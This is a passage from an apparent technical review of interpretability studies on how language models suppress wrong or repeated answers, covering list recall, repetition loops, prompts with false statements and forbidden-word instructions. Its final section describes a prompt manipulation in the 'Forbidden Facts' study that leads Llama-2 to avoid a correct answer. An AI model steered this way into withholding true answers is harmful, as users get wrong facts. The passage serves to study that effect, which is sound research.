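The search for a suppressed rival answer has also been incomplete. Lv and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the country and its capital but not of other capitals, and the Chinchilla study tracked only the leading token. Both could have missed a component that made a rival such as "Rome" less likely by reducing some head's attention.

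The closest recent test is in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which examined Gemma 3 12B on 1,540 pairs of questions, one with a negation that reverses the correct answer and one without. Restoring only what head 31.13 had contributed from the answer's tokens in the version without the negation made the original answer about 14 percent more probable and the alternative about 3 percent less probable. Restoring the complete outputs of five selected heads closed 21.4 percent of the gap between the two versions, compared with 2.1 percent for random heads. The difference was smaller in the 4-billion-parameter model, where the selected heads closed 29.5 percent of the gap and random heads closed 12.0 percent.

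Negation therefore seems to reduce some heads' support for an answer that has become wrong. The heads may attend less to the answer's tokens, which would be attention suppression, or they may attend to them equally but write something different. Restoring a head's contribution changes both at once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. These questions also differ from plain recall because the prompt already contains the answer's tokens, which the heads can read.

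## Suppression when several answers are listed

A request for several facts is a fairer test of the analogy than a question about a single capital. Given "List three cities from the U.S.A.: 1. Los Angeles 2. San Francisco 3.", a model has to recall a third city and avoid the first two. Those two are wrong because they have already occurred, much as "John" is wrong in IOI, so the model can use repetition to detect them. Each used answer also has its own position, so a head could attend less to one of them without ignoring the rest of the prompt.

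Unlike in IOI, the model has to recall the right answer, such as "Seattle". Lower attention to "Los Angeles" in the list would stop a head from copying it, but the model could recall it again from "U.S.A.".

### Two possible mechanisms

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) described two mechanisms a model could use for such lists, then looked for evidence of each.

- **IOI-like:** Some heads identify the used answers and change where later heads attend, so that the later heads do not promote those answers again. The later heads read from the subject, and different heads extract different cities.
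- **Promote, then suppress:** The model promotes all the cities it can recall, including those it has already listed. Copy suppression heads, like head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, then lower the used ones.

The IOI-like mechanism relies on attention suppression, unlike the alternative, which relies on output suppression. It needs different heads for different cities because a single attention weight on "U.S.A." can't separate one city from another. Its signal must also act through the queries at the last position, as in IOI, because "U.S.A." comes before the list.

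### Models and methods

Yan and Jia tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, two 32-layer models trained to follow instructions. They asked the models for three answers at a time and worded each request in three ways.

| Request | Subjects | All three right, Llama | All three right, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in a country | 168 | 72.8% | 70.2% |
| Songs by an artist | 2,077 | 13.3% | 10.6% |
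| Films with an actor | 8,790 | 14.1% | 9.1% |

The low scores for songs and films partly reflect obscure names, outdated data and a requirement that titles match exactly. Yan and Jia analysed only the lists with three correct, distinct answers. This restriction makes it likely that the model had stored the facts, but it also excludes every list with a repeated answer.

The study used four methods, always examining the last position before the model gave an answer. One of them, early decoding, converts the output of each attention layer and each MLP into token scores, as the logit lens does for the whole residual stream. Another was causal tracing, with noise added to either the subject or the earlier answers.

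Their third method, Token Lens, measures how much a whole layer's attention to chosen tokens, such as those of "Los Angeles", raises or lowers a token's score. Chughtai and colleagues used the same calculation for single heads. For the MLPs, Yan and Jia blocked the last position's attention to the chosen tokens (attention knockout) and measured how the MLPs' token scores changed.

All the scores are for the first token of an answer, and different titles can start with the same token. In one example, Llama lists "The Devil Wears Prada" and "The Iron Lady" as films with Meryl Streep. Both begin with "The", so the score of that token can't distinguish an answer already listed from a new one. City names are less likely to share a first token.

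### Promotion before suppression

The results, averaged over both models and all three datasets, fit the second mechanism better:

| Layers | Attention at the last position | MLPs at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | raises the subject | start to raise all three answers |
| Around 25 | slightly raises the answers, mainly for cities | raise all three answers |
| From about 28 | lowers used answers | lower used answers |
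| Final | raises answers, especially unused ones | raise answers, especially unused ones |

The early part of this sequence resembles the account of capitals in which heads copy "France" and an MLP promotes "Paris". Attention to the subject mostly promoted the subject's own name, and the MLPs promoted the answers much more strongly than attention did. When Yan and Jia blocked attention to the subject, the MLPs promoted the answers less. From about layer 28, attention to the subject suppressed the subject's name, which would also be a wrong answer.

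The MLPs promoted "Los Angeles" even after the model had listed it. This is the best evidence against a purely IOI-like mechanism, which should keep the model from promoting a used answer. Attention suppression is also less useful for recall when MLPs promote the answers. If an MLP at the last position retrieves several cities from the copied name "U.S.A.", no attention weight affects only "Los Angeles".

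The late suppression starts with attention to the used answers. Token Lens showed that attention to "Los Angeles" in the list lowered the score of "Los Angeles" in the last layers. Blocking attention to the used answers also made the MLPs lower those answers' scores less, so the MLPs seem to amplify a signal that attention brings to the last position.

The answers already listed also help the model recall new ones. When attention to them was blocked, the MLPs gave less support to answers the model had not yet listed. Causal tracing is also evidence that the earlier answers play a substantial role. After noise was added to either the subject or the earlier answers, restoring the most important states raised the right answer's probability by about 55 percentage points. But adding noise to "Los Angeles" removes both the information that the city has been listed and any help it gives with recall,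 so this test can't separate the two roles.

Yan and Jia repeated the token analyses on correct lists of five films and found the same patterns. These were the only longer lists with enough examples from both models. Listing ten answers proved too difficult for the models. Llama listed ten correct cities for 56 of 154 countries, and Mistral did so for 45.

### What the decoded outputs leave open

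The negative scores are good evidence of output suppression, but they do not rule out attention suppression as well. When a head copies less of "Los Angeles" because it attends to the name less, its contribution moves towards zero but doesn't become negative. Decoding the output can't show how large that contribution would otherwise have been.

Adding up the heads in a layer makes this harder to see. Suppose a copying head would normally add 2 to the score of "Los Angeles", but attention suppression cuts this to 0.5 and another head subtracts 1.5. Suppose that in a second model, the copying head still adds 2 and the other head subtracts 3. Token Lens gives −1 in both cases, although only the first model uses attention suppression.

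Yan and Jia also counted how often each head promoted or suppressed the subject or any of the three answers. They found that heads that promoted more often also tended to suppress more often. They conclude that most heads do both and that recall and suppression may not be independent.

This classification is too coarse to settle the question. A head counts as promoting a token if its contribution is more than one standard deviation above its layer's average, and as suppressing it if the contribution is more than one standard deviation below. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a head that adds 0.5 counts as suppressing the token even though it raises the score. A head that raises "Seattle" and lowers "U.S.A." counts as both promoting and suppressing, regardless of its effect on "Los Angeles". Most heads also had low rates of both promotion and suppression.

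There is some reason to expect attention suppression in lists. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small are active on web text mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. In a comma-separated list, these heads attend from the commas to earlier items.

The same study tested the S-inhibition heads on a task called Laundry List. The prompt names several objects, then names all but one of them again, and the model has to supply the missing object. The S-inhibition heads attended to all the repeated objects. When the experimenters set the signals from three of these heads to values that directed a mover head towards the missing object's place in the list, accuracy with three objects rose from 64 to 86 percent.

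This resembles listing facts, but the missing object is already in the prompt, so the model can copy it. The experimenters also used the position of the right answer to choose the signals. Their result shows that these heads can influence which item the model copies from a list, but not that Llama or Mistral uses similar heads to avoid repeating cities it has already named.

### A patching experiment that could settle it

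The decisive experiment would restore the attention that the promoting heads would have if no city had been used:

1. Run the prompt up to "1.", where the model answers "Los Angeles", and save the queries at the last position.
2. Run the prompt up to "3." and find the heads that raise the score of "Los Angeles", whether they read it from the list or from "U.S.A.".
3. Repeat that run with the saved queries in those heads, while holding fixed the outputs of the components that lower "Los Angeles".

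At "1." the model has not yet given any answers to suppress. If using the queries from "1." at "3." makes the model answer "Los Angeles" again, attention suppression was preventing that answer. If those queries hardly change the score of "Los Angeles", the experimenter should instead remove the negative contributions of the late layers. If the model then answers "Los Angeles", it relies on output suppression. If both changes have an effect, the model uses both kinds of suppression. If a head both raises and lowers the city's score, the experimenter would have to separate the head's contributions by the position it reads from.

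Moving queries between prompts is feasible in large models. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave Llama-70B lists and asked it to pick out one kind of item. They moved the queries of selected attention heads from a prompt that asked for a fruit, for example, into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. Those heads then attended to the fruit in the new list. Across tests like this with types of object, the model ranked the item that matched the first prompt's request above the rest of the new list 86 percent of the time.

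Their study also found that changing one head was often not enough, because other heads compensated, so the experimenters had to change a selected set together. The method also worked poorly when the question came before the list. In that order, the model relied more on marking the matching items in their own vectors as it read them. A request for three cities also comes before the answers, so the vector at "Los Angeles" could already mark the city as a used answer. Such a mark could affect the keys, so in addition to replacing the queries, the experimenter would need to replace the key at "Los Angeles" with one from a sentence that merely mentions the city.

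### Lists that collapse into repetition

Yan and Jia studied only lists in which the models avoided repeating an answer. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues studied failures in four of Google's Gemma 4 models in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026). They requested eight lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of *The Wire*, and ran each request eight times with and without a reasoning stage before the answer.

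Some runs repeated a short phrase until they reached the length limit. In others, the numbering continued but the model began giving the same answer for every entry. The smallest model, E2B, looped in seven of eight runs when asked for constellations without a reasoning stage. In one of these runs, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, but entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans".

List length alone does not explain these failures. None of the four models looped on the 151 original Pokémon in this first set of runs, but E4B looped on the 14 episodes of the television series *Firefly* in seven of eight runs without reasoning. Lazaridis and colleagues note that the models are often unsure of those episodes. Gaps in recall could cause such failures in a model that promotes answers and then suppresses the used ones, because lowering the score of "Volans" helps only if another constellation scores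 high enough to replace it. The study did not test this explanation.

To reduce the loops, the researchers searched for MLP neurons to switch off, amplify or reverse. In the 26B model, which chooses among many small MLPs called experts for each token, they disabled three experts. They then tested the edits on new runs, mostly with reworded versions of the requests that had caused loops.

| Model | Edit | Loops before, of 96 | Loops after, of 96 |
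|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |

The edits did not identify a circuit for avoiding repetition. In the 26B model, editing the chosen experts worked no better than editing random ones. When the researchers ranked neurons again using different loops from the same request, the 100 highest-ranked neurons overlapped by only about 10 percent in E4B and 20 percent in 31B. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) also found that attention heads contribute differently to the first repetitions and to later cycles, so the component that fails to stop the second "Volans" may not be the one that sustains the loop by the fortieth.

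One measurement resembles Yan and Jia's late suppression. In a loop from the 26B model, removing the MLP output at layer 26 of 30 raised the probability of the repeated token by 14 percentage points, so this MLP was lowering that probability. Removing attention at layer 16 lowered it by 24 points. These results come from a single loop, though, and the experimenters used zero ablation.

The repetition penalty, a common remedy for loops, is a crude form of output suppression that lowers the score of every token that has already occurred, whether or not repeating it would be wrong. With a strong penalty, 22 of E4B's 30 attempts to write a long program ran to the length limit with increasingly invalid code, partly because programs have to reuse the same commands. A model's own suppression has to be more selective, since a list of cities needs the same punctuation after every number but a different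 city each time.

Stopping repetition also does not supply missing facts. Lazaridis and colleagues let the 31B model reason longer about the three most difficult lists, in 48 runs before the edit and 48 after. Runs stuck in an exact loop until the length limit fell from 24 to 10, but runs still revising uncertain answers at the limit rose from 6 to 26. The number of runs that finished naturally fell from 16 to 10.

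## Suppression when the prompt contradicts the fact

After "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". Like "John" in IOI, "Google" is a wrong answer with its own position in the prompt, so a late head could attend to it less. As in the lists of cities, the correct answer still has to come from the model's parameters.

In IOI, repetition marks "John" as the name to avoid. In this prompt, however, the words "iPhone was developed by" occur twice, and an induction head that finds the first occurrence raises the score of "Google". To mark "Google" as false, a component would have to compare it with a stored fact.

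The analogy needs a selective suppressor, a component that lowers "Google" because it conflicts with the stored fact. A component that lowers any word the model is about to copy would also lower "Apple" if the prompt had stated that instead, so it would help recall only when the prompt's answer was false.

### Heads that favour the memorised or the stated capital

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick used capital cities to study this conflict in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023). Each of their 62,992 prompts contained a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the same country's capital. Models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families gave the memorised capital more often when the country was common in training text, and larger models gave it more often overall.

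To find heads that affect the choice, the researchers calculated each head's direct contribution to the difference between the two cities' logits on 200 prompts. They then multiplied a chosen head's output by a constant. Normally, Pythia-1.4B gave the stated city 26 percent of the time and the memorised one 43 percent. When they multiplied the output of head 15.7 by a negative number, the model gave the stated city 86.2 percent of the time and the memorised one 4 percent.

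Strengthening head 15.7 to increase memorised answers was much less effective, raising their share only from 43 to 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough to restore recall, since MLPs also store facts.

The large effect is easy to overinterpret because a negative multiplier makes head 15.7 write the reverse of its usual output, rather than just removing it. The multiplier also raised the number of answers that began by repeating the prompt's sentence ("The capital of [country] is") from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92 percent of the answers with this opening gave the stated city. Yu and colleagues suspect that weakening the head frees the model to copy, but they did not test this.

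The head also does not seem to distinguish true answers from false ones. Its weights mainly write words connected with places, such as "Naples" and "Guatemala". When the experimenters applied the same scaling on CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many topics, the model gave both the memorised answers and those stated in the prompt less often.

The logit difference can't show whether head 15.7 raises "Warsaw" or lowers "London". The analysis of the head's weights can't either, because it breaks the head's matrix into directions whose signs are arbitrary. It shows only which words the head affects.

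### Where GPT-2 and Pythia settle the conflict

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked at the two scores separately. For each of two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, they took 10,000 facts from CounterFact and put "Redefine:" and a false statement before each prompt. The false token scored higher than the true one 96 percent of the time in GPT-2 and 70 percent in Pythia. Ortu and colleagues consider the false token the appropriate answer after "Redefine:", even though it is factually wrong.

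In GPT-2's early layers, the logit lens shows the true answer and the false token at different positions. At the subject of the false statement, the first MLP raises the true answer's average logit from 3.3 to 13.1. After the first attention layer, the false token's logit is highest at its own position, where it averages 19.8. Information about both reaches the last position after six or seven layers. The false token's logit there peaks at about 30 in layer 10, then falls slightly.

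Attention contributes more than the MLPs to the gap between the two tokens. Its largest contribution is in layer 9, where it favours the false token by about 1.4. It favours the true token only in layer 11, by about 0.8. The MLPs' largest contribution, about 0.75, also favours the false token.

A few heads account for most of this, and several of them belong to the IOI circuit:

| Heads in GPT-2 small | Role in IOI | Effect after a false statement |
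|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | mover heads | favour the false token |
| 10.10 | backup mover head | favours the false token |
| 10.7, 11.10 | negative heads | lower the false token |

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 supply about 70 percent of all the attention heads' contributions against the false token. They lower the false token, "Google", rather than raise the true answer, "Apple". Their average contributions to the false token's logit are −1.13 and −1.05, by far the lowest of any heads, and they add less to the true answer than the average head in their layers. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13 to 0.65 percent.

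They conclude that the fact wins mostly because these heads lower the false token's score. This conclusion covers only direct contributions at the last position, so it leaves out the MLPs that add "Apple" at the subject. Lowering the score of "Google" could not produce "Apple" unless something else had already given "Apple" a high score.

The suppression also acts on the output. The most active heads all attend strongly to the false token, whichever answer they favour, so the model shows no sign of keeping its attention away from "Google". The S-inhibition heads could still reduce the movers' attention somewhat, but Ortu and colleagues would have missed this because they measured only direct effects on the logits.

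To strengthen the suppression, the experimenters multiplied the attention from the last position to the false token by 5 in heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 and in three heads of Pythia. The share of false answers fell from 96 to 50 percent in GPT-2 and from 70 to 50 percent in Pythia. Making these heads attend more to the false token helped the true one, the reverse of what happens with an IOI mover.

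By contrast, strengthening head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4B produced only a small gain. Ortu and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference, including their wider range of topics and their more precise intervention, which changed each head's attention to a single position.

### What the heads suppress when the statement is true

Both kinds of suppressor would lower "Google" in these experiments. Campregher, Chen and colleagues distinguished them in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) by putting the true answer in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". A selective suppressor should not lower "Apple", even when strengthened.

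The more the experimenters increased the same heads' attention to the stated answer, the less often the models gave that answer, even though it was true. GPT-2 gave it less than 90 percent of the time at five times the normal attention, and less than 70 percent of the time at ten times. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70 percent at ten times the normal attention, and most of its other answers were "the" or "also". The researchers conclude that these heads suppress copying in general.

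This fits the earlier account of copy suppression in head 10.7. Such a head responds to what the model is already predicting, so it needs no information about what is true.

The experiment does not rule out some selectivity at normal strength. Campregher and colleagues measured the models' final answers, not how much each head ordinarily lowers true and false statements. A head might lower "Google" somewhat more than "Apple" and still do harm when strengthened tenfold. An experimenter could test this by comparing the head's normal output on pairs of true and false prompts in which the model predicts the stated word equally strongly. Without that match, a difference could reflect the strength of the prediction rather than its truth.

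Campregher and colleagues also found that many of the true answers might not require recall. In 62.3 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as "Apple A5" contains "Apple". With the heads' attention increased tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71 percent of these prompts. On the other prompts, it gave the true answer only 23 percent of the time and neither the true nor the false answer 45 percent of the time. Lowering a false answer such as "Google" may often have let the model copy the true one, such as "Apple", from the subject instead.

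Pythia-6.9B provides better evidence of recall. Only 28.6 percent of its prompts contained the answer in the subject. On the other prompts, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30 to about 40 percent.

Copying also depends on how closely the two sentences match. The researchers reworded one or both of them and counted GPT-2's true answers:

| False statement | Text to complete | True answers normally | True answers with five times the attention |
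|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone was developed by Google. | iPhone was developed by | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. | iPhone was developed by | 21.9% | 76.5% |
| Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google. | Consider iPhone. It was developed by | 0.5% | 29.0% |

The statement is equally false in every row, but the model gives the true answer most often when the sentences are worded differently. If the model were checking the statement against memory, matching wording should matter less. A copying mechanism that weakens when there is less to match explains the pattern more easily.

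### Problems with the facts and with larger models

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found another problem in the data. Ortu and colleagues meant to include only facts that each model completed correctly without the false statement. But the true answer was GPT-2's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, compared with 9,137 for Pythia. GPT-2 would therefore have missed the true answer on nearly half of its prompts even without competition.

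After filtering the prompts properly, Dotsinski and colleagues still reproduced the main results about attention and specialised heads in both models. They could not confirm that in Pythia the subject's position holds the factual information. Strengthening the suppressing heads also did not work on topics that were rare in the original data.

Attention heads have much less distinct roles in Llama 3.1 8B. One head, 27.20, strongly favours the false token, but many heads support the true answer. A circuit with two dominant suppressors may therefore be specific to GPT-2, or at least to smaller and older models.

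Even in Pythia-6.9B, the effects of heads vary with the kind of answer. Campregher and colleagues found that head 24.5 favours the false answer when it is a place and the true answer when it is a language. On average, the two effects nearly cancel, so a search for heads that always favour the true answer would miss it. In a study of a single relation, such specialisation could look like selectivity for truth.

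### The same conflict in 31 models

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the capitals test and added five other relations, using 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Larger models again relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all the relations. Other earlier findings replicated less consistently. A country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 models but none in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

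Changing the question's wording had a larger effect than many changes of model. After a false statement, Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital when the prompt used the original question format, but it did so 95 percent of the time when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Any suppression of the stated city must therefore depend heavily on the prompt's wording, and estimates from a single template could be far too high or too low.

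When the prompt stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model chose it in 85 to 97 percent of cases. If the models detected and suppressed repeated candidates, as the IOI circuit does, the repetition should have made them less likely to choose it.

The other variation changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", which explicitly marks "London" as wrong. This made little difference to Pythia-160M, but the share of prompts on which Pythia-12B preferred "London" fell by 42 percentage points. Larger models can evidently use a cue that a stated candidate is wrong. They may do so by attending less to the candidate, lowering its score or supporting the true answer more.

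Fouilhé and colleagues did not intervene on any heads, so their results can't distinguish between these possibilities. In their logit lens measurements, the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the layers in every model family. They caution that some apparent copying reflects missing knowledge. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not answer the questions about who wrote a book, even when the prompt contained no false statement, so they had no memorised answer to give instead.

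### Turning attention away from the false answer

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, produced something closer to attention suppression. They tested Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and the smaller OLMo-2 1B, all trained to follow instructions. For each fact, they wrote one sentence that made a false claim about the subject and another that mentioned the same false answer in an unrelated context. They averaged the models' internal vectors over thousands of such sentences and took the difference:

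$$v = \mu_{\text{unrelated}} - \mu_{\text{false claim}}$$

Adding a positive multiple of v should make the model treat a false claim in the prompt as irrelevant and recall the true answer, while subtracting it should make the model copy the false answer. The researchers tested this on facts that each model could both recall and copy.

When a prompt made a false claim, the models almost never gave the true answer. Adding 30 times v at the false answer's position in an early layer raised the share of true answers on one set of questions to 66 percent in Gemma2-2B and 74 percent in T5Gemma-2B, but to only 25 percent in OLMo-2.

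In Gemma2-2B, later layers then attended less to the false answer and more to the subject, and the true answer overtook the false one. This is the pattern the analogy requires, in which a change in an earlier layer reduces attention to a wrong candidate and the right answer overtakes it. It also shows that the model could still recall the fact once it attended less to the false answer.

But the experimenters supplied the signal and chose where to put it. As with the S-inhibition heads in Colored Objects, the result shows that a model can respond to attention suppression, but not that it produces any itself. The vector v is also the difference between a relevant and an irrelevant sentence, so it may represent relevance rather than falsehood. Unlike the S-inhibition signals, it can act through the keys, because it is added at the false answer's position. Adding v at the last position made the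 models copy less but did not bring back the true answer.

Farahani and colleagues also report that restoring recall made the text much less fluent, which suggests that part of the effect came from damage to the false answer's vector. Inducing copying took only a tenth of the intervention strength, worked from any of the three positions they tried and did little harm to fluency. They therefore call copying easier to induce than recall, although it was not more successful at its best settings. In Gemma2-2B, its success rate peaked at 34 percent on the same questions.

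### Forbidding the right answer

An instruction can also make a model suppress a true answer. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2 chat models to answer truthfully but never to say a certain word. For example, a model might be forbidden to say "California" and then have to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The odds of the right answer were more than a thousand times lower when it was forbidden than when a wrong answer was forbidden.

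In the 7-billion-parameter model, 35 of 1,057 components (28 attention heads and 7 MLPs) were enough to reproduce the full effect through their direct contributions to the output. The top ten heads put an average of 19.6 percent of their attention on the forbidden word, compared with 0.9 percent for the rest, and they tend to suppress whatever token they attend to. This is output suppression, but the components involved vary widely. The most important head put 57.1 percent of its attention on the forbidden word, while another of the 28 put only 0.04 percent there.

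These heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the right answer than when it wasn't. The instruction alone can't explain that difference, since it forbids a word in both cases. Like head 10.7, the heads seem to respond partly to what the model is about to predict.

The suppressing heads can also suppress a correct answer that the prompt mentions but doesn't forbid. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, the model completed the Golden Gate Bridge prompt with "California" 96.3 percent of the time. When the researchers described the assistant as "from California" in the instructions, that fell to 17.7 percent and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Replacing the top suppressing head's output with its output from the prompt without that phrase made "California" the top answer again, at 37.3 percent. The attack also worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, but the researchers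 found no version that worked on the 70-billion-parameter model, whose heads they had studied less closely.
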